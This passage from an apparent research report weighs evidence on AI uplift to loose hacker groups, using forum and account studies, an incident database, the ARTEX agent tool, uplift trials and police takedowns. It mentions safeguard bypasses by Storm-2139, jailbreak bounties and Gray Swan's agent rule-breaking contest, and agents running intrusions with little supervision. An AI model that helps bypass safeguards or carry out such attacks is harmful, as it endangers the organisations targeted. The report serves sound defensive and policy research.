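The account with the highest possible score belonged to a spying operation that Anthropic had attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The operation scored higher because the attackers had built software around the model that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. Hughes and colleagues question how well this worked and cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate. Guru and colleagues still expect such software to separate dangerous users from the rest in future. If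 they are right, loose groups have more to gain than the skill figures suggest, because thousands of people can run software that one person wrote.

The unit of analysis is the account, as in other company records, so a loose group would be hard to find in these data. If 200 members of a hacktivist channel each asked Claude for help with a small program, most would get low scores and many would leave too little detail to enter the study. One account can also have several users. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts on the forums, so a banned "actor" with an unusually wide range of techniques may be several customers of the same reseller. Anthropic's investigators may well link accounts internally, but the published figures do not show those links.

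### Counting published attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public database of cyberattacks with credible reports of AI use. Each entry covers one operation. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 entries, with the evidence for AI use graded as confirmed in 146, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. A case counts as confirmed when the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has direct evidence.

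| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out part or all of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

In the remaining 197 cases, AI only assisted a person, such as by writing a message or faking a voice. The compilers warn that their count includes only incidents that people noticed and wrote up. Some of the growth probably comes from reporting, because AI use is more newsworthy than it used to be and attackers' software now leaves clearer signs of it. Reporting less easily explains the rise from none to 45% in the share of attacks that AI partly ran, though journalists are more likely to write about an autonomous attack than an ordinary one. Only 57 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers.

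The database's headline figures don't sort attackers by type, but its entry names allow a rough count for the early part of the record. Of the 46 attacks dated up to February 2025, 13 involved state-linked hackers, and most of the others were scams and impersonations by criminals. Only two (about 4%) had any connection with hacktivism, one by the Iranian front group CyberAv3ngers and the other by the ransomware gang FunkSec. Neither group was a crowd of volunteers. The count leaves out 2026, the year most of the reports come from.

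By contrast, ENISA classed 57% of the EU incidents it recorded in 2025 as ideology-driven. The gap probably exists because hacktivists mostly mount denial-of-service attacks with ready-made programs. If a volunteer used a chatbot to fix an error, the victim would find no trace of it, and nobody would investigate an outage that lasted an afternoon. Hacktivists may therefore use AI as much as anyone else and still hardly appear in a database of AI incidents.

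### Groups and individuals behind the reports

The cases in which somebody has described the attackers are more useful than the totals for judging what AI does for a group.

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers, the type of equipment they had attacked a year earlier. The company concluded that the model gave them only limited, incremental help, which they could have got from public tools that don't use AI. The case confirms that attackers operating under a hacktivist name use AI, but it is evidence about state actors rather than loosely coordinated groups.

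FunkSec is closer to a real hybrid of hacktivism and ransomware crime. It appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware group that month. The security firm Check Point judged that its members were inexperienced and that AI had helped them write their software, and it linked some of them to earlier hacktivism. Many of the stolen files they published seemed to come from older hacktivist leaks. AI may have helped a few amateurs look like a major gang, and the victim count reflects their publicity more than their ability.

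Storm-2139 is the best example of a loose network that depended on AI. Microsoft, which named the network, sued it in December 2024 and two months later identified four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, some members made tools that used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and bypass their safeguards. Others adapted these tools and supplied them to users, who mostly made sexual and other prohibited images, including some of celebrities. The work was divided almost as it is among the makers, packagers and users of open-weight models, but the network needed continued access to a company's service. The accounts belonged to the victims, so account records in such cases can mislead about who used the service.

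Small groups with no stable organisation have also broken into companies. In February 2025 Japanese police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 who had used ChatGPT to improve a program that broke into the systems of the mobile operator Rakuten, though *AI Hacking Incidents* grades the AI use as suspected. The boys took out phone contracts in other people's names and resold them. They had reportedly met online, much like the young hackers who formed cells within the Com, and AI probably gave them help they would otherwise have needed from a more experienced friend.

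A case in Mexico is the nearest thing to a large success by AI-assisted hacktivists, if the description holds. A daily.dev summary of a Dark Reading article says a small hacktivist group allegedly used Claude and ChatGPT to help steal more than 195 million identity and tax records from at least nine government agencies. The security firm Gambit found the attackers' conversations with the models, which is direct evidence of AI use. The attackers' identity is much less certain, since other press coverage described a single hacker. Some of the bodies named also denied any breach. Even if hacktivists were responsible, they were a handful of people working together as a closed cell, not a loosely coordinated group.

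Lone attackers have done as much as any of these groups. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. An operation of this size would once have needed several people. The forum study describes AI use on the forums in the same period as prosaic, so a few individuals were apparently doing what ordinary forum members could not.

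### The agent tools of autumn 2026

In July 2026, after the forum study and Anthropic's account study had ended, a developer published ARTEX, a free program that lets AI agents test an organisation's computer systems for weaknesses. It connects to whichever AI model the user chooses. Security professionals use such tools with their clients' permission. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used it against organisations around the world since at least August. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

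ARTEX is the kind of shared tool that should help a loose group most. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Its developer removed the original on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied and adapted it. In *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), The Hacker News reports that 8,427 publicly reachable ARTEX control panels had been found by 24 November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these, so the figure is not a count of attackers. Still, removing the original did not stop ARTEX from spreading, just as bans on hosting sites had not stopped image models from spreading.

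The known attackers, however, are not loose collectives. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes them as cybercriminals and nation-states. Microsoft attributed one campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state, and the security firm CrowdStrike tied another to a group based in China. The second campaign targeted more than 200 organisations and got as far as planting malicious software at nine of them. Criminals also used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

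The FBI's alert said that the campaign Microsoft investigated had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer organisations. A reprint six days later, in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), instead refers to "attempted sign-ins", and Microsoft also described attempts. The original wording would have led readers to think that all the targeted organisations had been compromised.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, extended the concern from ARTEX to all tools of its kind. The warning uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a Trump administration executive order requires, Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI said that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government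 and law enforcement. It named no victims or culprits and gave no total.

Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency thinks these frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. This is consistent with the forum study, which found that AI sped up existing business and found nothing technically new.

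*Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice from the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dated 24 November 2026, announced Switzerland's first confirmed cases of such attacks, in at least two critical sectors, and reported that every attack the NCSC knew of had succeeded. Two days later, the NCSC's director updated the count to five attacks, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, with no major disruption. Nobody knows who the attackers were.

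The success rate of four out of five may be too high, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation that repels an AI agent may never notice or report it. The same notice says that the number of such tools available online had almost doubled since October. The Swiss NCSC takes this as a sign that their use is spreading, which is plausible, though the figure counts programs rather than the people who run them.

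### Why the sources disagree

| Source | Whom it covers | Period | What gets a case included | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open cybercrime forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | Somebody talks about AI in public | Successful users may keep quiet |
| Guru and colleagues | Users of Anthropic's models | March 2025 to March 2026 | Anthropic detects and bans the account, with enough detail | Failed beginners drop out, and the company benefits from showing that it catches attackers |
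| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Attacks worldwide | January 2023 to November 2026 | Somebody publishes evidence of AI use | Striking cases, and firms that sell protection |
| FBI and Swiss NCSC | Organisations that report attacks | August to December 2026 | A victim or investigator tells the authorities | An agency that warns too late pays more than one that warns too often |

These differences explain most of the disagreement. The forums cover typical aspiring hackers, while the incident reports cover exceptional ones. Both can be accurate, just as the typical defacer in the Ukraine war was harmless while one person defaced hundreds of sites. Anthropic's accounts fall in between because they belong to people who did enough to get caught.

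Much of the remaining difference between the sources comes from their dates. The forum study mainly covers the period to the end of 2025, when a beginner who wanted to use AI had to ask a chatbot for code and know what to do with it. By autumn 2026, a beginner could download a program that made most of the decisions. Hughes and colleagues said that a new invention might later spread beyond its niche, and ARTEX may be such an invention. We can't tell whether ordinary forum members can do more with such tools than they could with chatbots until somebody repeats the forum study on posts from after July 2026.

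The sources also cover different models. Anthropic's records cover only its own, and 80% of the users in the account study worked through its coding agent. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that investigators traced to attackers. A company's threat report will therefore miss many of the people who now use the most capable shared tools. If the company's safeguards improve, it may record fewer attackers simply because they have switched to other companies' models.

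No source documents a large hacktivist collective whose ordinary members use AI to attack, but none of the sources is well suited to finding one. The forum study covers people who mostly want money, company records split a group into separate accounts, and incident reports omit the minor attacks that volunteers carry out. The absence is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic change, which would have appeared in victims' reports however the attackers were organized, but poor evidence against a modest one.

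The evidence indicates that AI has so far helped people who were already organised or who needed no organisation. The serious cases involve state groups, criminal gangs, small cells and individuals. The theory suggested that modest help from AI would favour crowds and strong help would favour individuals, but forum members hardly pooled what they learned during the years of modest help. They had commercial reasons to keep their methods to themselves, so activists might have behaved differently. A loose network can also organise around AI when its members want images, as Storm-2139 did.

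Loose networks have a clearer role as suppliers. Strangers copied ARTEX, adapted it and kept it available after its author withdrew it. Better-organised attackers then used their versions. As with modified AI models, keeping the tool from attackers would mean dealing with many people who may have no interest in attacking anyone.

Volunteers could still take up the same tools. Members of NoName057(16) already run an attack program that they probably don't understand, and they would need little more technical skill to use an AI agent. They would need more commitment, because breaking into a network carries a greater legal risk than helping to slow down a website, and somebody has to pay for the model. Most volunteers in the two wars lost interest within weeks even when attacking was free and easy. It seems likelier that a few committed members would use agents than that a channel of thousands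 would all break into networks, and those few would need the rest mainly as an audience.

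## Experiments on AI help for individuals, small teams and crowds

Forum posts, banned accounts and incident reports show what people did with AI, but not what they would have done without it. Researchers can estimate the difference with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign participants to either a group with AI or a control group with ordinary internet access. Both groups attempt the same task, and ideally the assessors who score the results don't know who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than those who don't.

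A trial measures uplift only for the unit the researchers assigned. Applying a result about individuals to a closed cell requires extra assumptions, and applying it to a crowd requires many more.

### Biology novices working alone

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models without the filters applied to the public versions.

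Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. AI seemed to help with the earlier stages. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

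Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos may convey some of the hands-on knowledge that people struggle to put in writing. Strangers post these videos, so even the control group had a form of help from a crowd. But participants could only read and watch what others had already posted. Hong and colleagues banned forum questions and blocked messaging to simulate a novice with no outside help.

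If about 5% of novices can finish, a group of 50 working separately would very probably include at least one who does, with or without AI. That person's success would be of limited use to a loose group, because laboratory skill can't be shared online. The participants also had a fully stocked laboratory, which a group of strangers would lack.

AI helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices eight sets of questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten participants did all the work on six of the eight sets, using AI for some tasks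 and not for others. The large average gain therefore depends heavily on a few people who were not randomly assigned.

The AI models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. A loose group could help close this gap, because a good prompt or a small program that improves a model's answers is easy to share. One of the laboratory trial's designers similarly notes that outsiders may take months to build tools on top of a model (METR, 2026). Trials that isolate novices and test new models may therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with them. But sharing tips may not be enough, since the laboratory participants who used AI the most did no better than the others at growing cells.

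Good answers from a model do not guarantee a better plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes part of Amazon's testing of a model before release, in which non-experts played attackers and wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological attacks.

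The result also depends on which tools the control group has. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared novices using its open-weight model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model, and found no material uplift. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether one more release would increase the risk, but it can't show how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides. If every developer compares its model with the previous one, each release could look harmless while the total uplift keeps growing.

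Trained people may gain more from AI than novices. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even their best plans were not fully workable. This matters for a loose group mainly if it happens to attract someone with that training.

### Novices in cyber tasks

The best trial of AI help for hacking is RAND's study for the UK's AI Security Institute, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI help, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. They ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were expert hackers.

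Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence that AI helps novices most.

AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think that AI gave people some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. Such help could keep volunteers in a campaign when they would otherwise give up at the first error message. But the trial participants had agreed to spend hours on the tasks, so they may have been more patient than a typical volunteer.

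These results were soon out of date. Four weeks after RAND published the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models, had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. They ran the agent themselves, but their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They concluded that anyone who could install the agent could do the same.

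This fits the prediction that strong AI favours individuals. But the simulated targets did not defend themselves, and a real organisation might detect the agent and shut it out. In another result, an AI model found what a different model had already done to a target and built on it, which saved time and money. So attackers could benefit from one another's work without being in contact.

### Small teams

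RAND ran the first well-known uplift trial to use teams. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 cells of three researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four cells could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

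The cells with AI averaged 3.30 and those without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few cells, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points with AI to a gain of about 0.8. No plan was good enough to carry out. The result is weak evidence about current models, but the exercise is still unusual because it compared closed cells.

The members of a cell mattered more than whether it had AI. Mouton and colleagues added three cells with different backgrounds, all with AI. Two cells without much knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last. The other cell, whose members were skilled at getting past AI safeguards, had the highest score, although its plan skipped a review stage that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. It succeeded on the biological side mostly by reading academic papers carefully, not by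 using the AI model. A loose group can't choose its members as carefully as a researcher can, but the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain three people with these skills.

A business experiment is a better test of whether AI can replace a colleague. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) report a 2024 study of 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The employees spent a day on a real product problem. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague from another department, and with or without a GPT-4 tool. Evaluators scored the proposals without knowing how people had worked.

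| | Gain in average quality over working alone without AI (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made almost no difference. However, pairs with AI produced proposals in the top 10% about twice as often as individuals with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI and teamwork may be especially powerful together, but the pairs' advantage may come only from having two people, as in the best-shot formula. If two individuals with AI each wrote their own proposal, the chance that at least one reached the top 10% would be 1 − (1 − 0.077)², or 14.8%, which is almost exactly the pairs' rate.

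Two separate workers would still need a way to pick the better proposal. Pairs without AI chose the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. If this carries over to loose groups, AI would help them more with producing options than with choosing among them, and choosing is already hard without a leader.

People who worked alone with AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy than pairs without it. AI might therefore provide some of the enjoyment that keeps people in a group. But a one-day experiment is weak evidence for this, and the hackers on cybercrime forums resented chatbot-written posts because they wanted human company.

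*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained more from AI than less skilled teams, whereas RAND's individual novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. The contest is weaker evidence because teams chose for themselves whether to use AI and Hack The Box sells training in this field.

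Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 15 teams completed every challenge in its 2026 contest for organisations, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The challenges changed each year, so AI may explain only part of the rise.

### Crowds against safeguards

Public contests to break a model's safeguards involve far more people than any uplift trial. In February 2025 Anthropic put a model with new filters online for a week and challenged the public to get forbidden answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them (1.2%) succeeded on all eight questions, and one found a universal jailbreak. In an earlier bounty on a stricter prototype, 183 people spent about 3,000 hours without finding one.

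Success was therefore rare, but a developer would still have reason to worry about large groups, because a random 100 of the 339 participants would have had a 75% chance of including at least one of the four who succeeded. Volunteers who enter such a contest are probably better at it than the average member of a hacktivist channel, so a real group might need to be much larger to have the same chance.

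The AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. About 60,000 attempts (3%) succeeded. This is the success rate per attempt, not per person, and one person could make thousands of attempts and reuse whatever worked.

These contests involved many people, but the participants mostly competed with each other. Anthropic offered its largest prizes to the first people to succeed, which gave them a reason to keep promising methods to themselves. The results therefore reflect many separate attempts more than a pooled effort.

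### The trial that is missing

The trials with random assignment differ in the size of the unit, the time allowed and the models.

| Study | Unit | Time allowed | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Three people | Seven weeks | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | One or two people | One day | A tool that ran on GPT-4 |
| Hong and colleagues | One person | Eight weeks | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 |
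| Zhang and colleagues (random for 47 of 57 people) | One person | Up to 13 hours per task | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Aguirre and colleagues | One person | Up to eight hours | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

None of these experiments let strangers pool their results over weeks, as a loose group would, and the laboratory trial specifically prevented pooling. METR says the trial directly tested only one threat model, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work, and calls for new designs for teams of experts. Testing loose groups also requires a new design.

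Researchers could study loosely coordinated groups with harmless tasks. An additive task might be transcribing old weather records, and a best-shot task might be finding a planted error in a program written for the study. A longer task might be building and programming a small weather station, which requires some hands-on work. A few thousand adults without relevant skills would attempt these over several weeks in one of four arms: alone, with a forum, with AI, or with both. Nobody would run the forums, and members could come and go freely.

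The comparison that matters most is whether AI helps more when people have a forum:

(both − forum) − (AI − alone)

The invented completion rates below show what different results would mean.

| Pattern | Alone | Forum | AI | Both | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the forum add up | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Individual trials give a fair estimate of the uplift to a group's members |
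| They reinforce each other | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | Individual trials underestimate the uplift to loose groups |
| AI replaces the forum | 10% | 20% | 40% | 40% | People with AI no longer need the group for this task |
| The forum does not help | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | Leaving loose groups out of the threat model costs little for this task |

The answer could well differ by task. The Procter & Gamble results suggest that AI would replace the forum on short tasks that one person can finish. Reinforcement seems more plausible on the weather station, because members could test one another's designs, as the hobbyists behind the printed gun did. A fifth pattern could also appear, in which "both" does worse than "AI" because people copy a confidently stated mistake from the forum.

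Besides measuring completion rates, researchers would need to compare the best result from a forum of 50 on the best-shot task with the best result from 50 people who worked alone. Otherwise, the forum would look good simply because it had more people. They could also measure how well a group spreads a success by checking how many of its least skilled members can reproduce the best result a week after someone posts it.

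The main statistical difficulty is that people in the same forum influence one another, so researchers must assign whole forums, not individuals, to study conditions. If forums have 50 members and a correlation of 0.1 between members' results, 2,000 people in 40 forums provide about as much information as 340 people working alone. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed cost, according to METR, and an online study would not need a laboratory. Speed may be a bigger problem. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, so researchers would probably have to repeat the study periodically.

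The researchers would also have to let people quit. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, who attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, whereas most volunteers in the Ukraine and Gaza wars lost interest within weeks. If AI or a forum keeps people involved for longer, that is a form of uplift to a loose group, and researchers would not see it if they paid everyone to stay.

Harmless tasks leave out the fear of arrest and the suspicion that another member is an informant, so a study like this would probably overestimate how freely criminals share. They also leave out anger and belief in a cause, which make some people work much harder than a study participant would. So the results would be more useful for comparing the four arms than for predicting how much a real group could do.

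## What has slowed loose groups down: before-and-after evidence

Police operations give a rough idea of how members of real groups react to the risk of arrest, which harmless experiments leave out. Theory and the case histories suggest that arresting prominent members should do little damage to a group without leaders. Removing something that all the members depend on, such as a website or an attack program, should do more damage, and so should adding effort or risk that puts off casual members. Since most volunteers lose interest within weeks, leaving a group alone might sometimes work as well as any intervention.

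Researchers can't assign police raids at random, so they compare activity before and after a raid. This can mislead, because police tend to act when a group is unusually busy, and its activity might have fallen anyway. The better studies compare activity after the raid with a forecast based on earlier trends, or with activity in places where the police did not act.

### Taking down rent-an-attack services

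The longest record is of booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks for as little as $10 a month. Their customers are a large, mostly unskilled crowd with no leader, and they depend on a few shared services. They are not a loose collective, though, since most share no cause and many only want to knock a rival out of an online game.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses records from decoy servers to model weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal peaks. It then looks for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method and four sources of attack data to study a larger police campaign that began in December 2022.

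| Intervention | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking forum HackForums closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences a man over the Mirai botnet (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
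| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 49 booter domains (December 2022) | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more domains (May 2023) | No clear fall | – |

Closing the forum section where customers found and compared booters had a much longer effect than removing the biggest single booter, which supports the idea that shared infrastructure matters. However, police also arrested 34 people in an international operation during the 13 weeks after the closure, so the closure may not have caused the whole effect. Court cases had no consistent effect, and Collier and colleagues point out that other events may have disrupted the market around the time of the Mirai sentence. They also looked for falls first and then matched them to events, so the table leaves out interventions that no fall followed, such as the two-year sentence that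 a British court gave the operator of another large booter in April 2017.

Many booters return quickly after a takedown. Of the 48 that the FBI targeted in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police seized in May 2023 returned. The two largest booters, which by their own counts carried out over half of all attacks, survived both rounds. Attacks tend to fall around Christmas, and two of the four datasets show a significant fall at the end of 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of the December 2022 takedown's effect as an upper limit. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used different data, also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 seizures.

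The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, yet the number of attacks recovered. Casual customers may have left while a committed minority carried on, or new booters may have taken over the business. Some heavy users bypassed the websites, using their own programs to send orders directly to the booter. One such program was still sending hundreds of requests a day to a seized service months after the seizure. If the committed minority does most of the damage, scaring off casual members shrinks a group without reducing its harm much.

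Even a small inconvenience can put off casual customers. In a study that Collier and colleagues cite, only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed booters' accounts. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway. Booters can also persist for years despite police action. US authorities seized a domain belonging to the booter NightmareStresser in 2022 and seized the service again in September 2026, as Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

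### Warning adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that attacks were illegal. It spent only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, indexing both to 100 in June 2016. In 2017 the British trend had a slope of 3.2 and the American one 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. Growth resumed in Britain a few months after the adverts stopped.

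Other European police forces copied the idea, with less success. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing the change in attacks on each country with adverts to the change in similar countries without them. Five campaigns had no clear effect. Relative to the comparison countries, attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones. Each comparison rests on only four or five countries, so two results in opposite directions look more like noise than an effect of the adverts. Moneva and Leukfeldt also note that British police were visiting some potential offenders at home while the 2018 adverts ran, which may explain part of the original result.

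In the same campaign as the 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest collapsed within about a week of its peak. Forum members started telling one another to stay away from such sites, and Vu and colleagues found that the belief that booters were legal had largely disappeared. These changes may discourage newcomers in ways that would not appear in six weeks of attack data.

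Police have since moved towards contacting customers directly. In April 2026, 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people they had identified as booter users, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. These warnings reach customers, whereas adverts also reach people who are only curious. Police could test whether the warnings work by sending them in random order and comparing people who have received one with people who have not yet.

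### Operation Eastwood

NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group whose volunteers run a shared attack program, is closer to a loose collective, though US prosecutors tie its organisers to the Russian state. Between 14 and 17 July 2025, police in several countries disrupted more than 100 of the computer systems behind its attacks, searched 24 homes and made arrests in France and Spain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood*. Police also warned more than a thousand volunteers that they could be prosecuted.

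In *Operation Eastwood*, the security firm Imperva counted the websites that the group listed as targets. In the month before the operation, the group listed about 10 a day. It published nothing from 18 to 22 July. From 23 July to 24 August it listed about 18 a day, 80% more than before. Almost half of the attacks in that period hit Germany, which had taken part in the operation. The group called this its campaign of retribution and announced alliances with five other hacktivist groups.

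The loss of its servers stopped the group for five days. The rise afterwards may have been a burst of anger that later faded, but Imperva's count ends too early to show whether it did. The group's pace also follows political events, and Imperva had no comparison group to account for them. Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* puts the group's average before the operation at 50 targets a day, compared with Imperva's 10, perhaps because it counted individual servers and Imperva counted websites. Figures from different firms therefore can't be combined to measure change.

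The number of targets doesn't show how many volunteers stayed. *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an estimate of 4,000 volunteers, so the police warned roughly a quarter of them. Even if everyone they warned had quit, the organisers could have kept listing targets for the rest. Most of the organisers were out of reach in Russia.

Intervening can provoke reprisals. After Dutch police helped to take down Webstresser in 2018, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks while they fell in most other countries. A visible operation also gives a group a new enemy and something to announce when its members might otherwise have been drifting away. But NoName057(16) pays its best volunteers, and there was little sign after three years that interest in it was fading. Waiting for members to lose interest seems more suitable for groups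 that form after a news event and have neither money nor organisers.

### Terrorgram after the arrests

The Terrorgram Collective, a network of neo-Nazi channels on Telegram, had leaders, and losing them weakened it. According to ISD's *Dismantling Digital Terror*, police arrested one leader in 2022 and another learned that he was under investigation. Two long-standing American members took over. They were skilled propagandists but poor organisers. After a supporter attacked a gay bar in Slovakia that October, the network never again produced material as influential as its earlier work. With nobody to restrain them, other members started reckless channels that attracted police attention. More arrests followed, and the collective had effectively collapsed by late 2024.

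This is the best evidence that arrests can substantially weaken loose networks. Terrorgram's thousands of readers could not replace its few skilled editors. If Freeman is right that every "structureless" group has an inner circle, police can look for that circle. Arrests also made the remaining members less careful, which helped investigators but might have led to more violence for a while.

The Terrorgram Collective's readers were harder to disperse. Britain banned the collective as a terrorist organisation in April 2024, and the United States listed it in January 2025. PBS Frontline's *Neo-Nazi Telegram Users Panic Amid Crackdown* reports that activity on allied channels at first surged after the US charges of September 2024. Telegram's announcement that it would pass data on rule-breakers to the authorities caused another round of panic. The ADL, an American anti-extremism group, reports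 that a new web forum for accelerationists had appeared by mid-2025. Some of the forum's early members called Terrorgram unproductive, but the collective's propaganda still inspires people.

It is too early to say whether the arrests reduced violence. ProPublica and Frontline linked 35 crimes to the network. If those crimes occurred at a steady average rate over five years, that would be seven a year, and chance alone would produce four or fewer in about one year in six. One or two quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the arrests reduced violence.

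### Civitai's ban on models of real people

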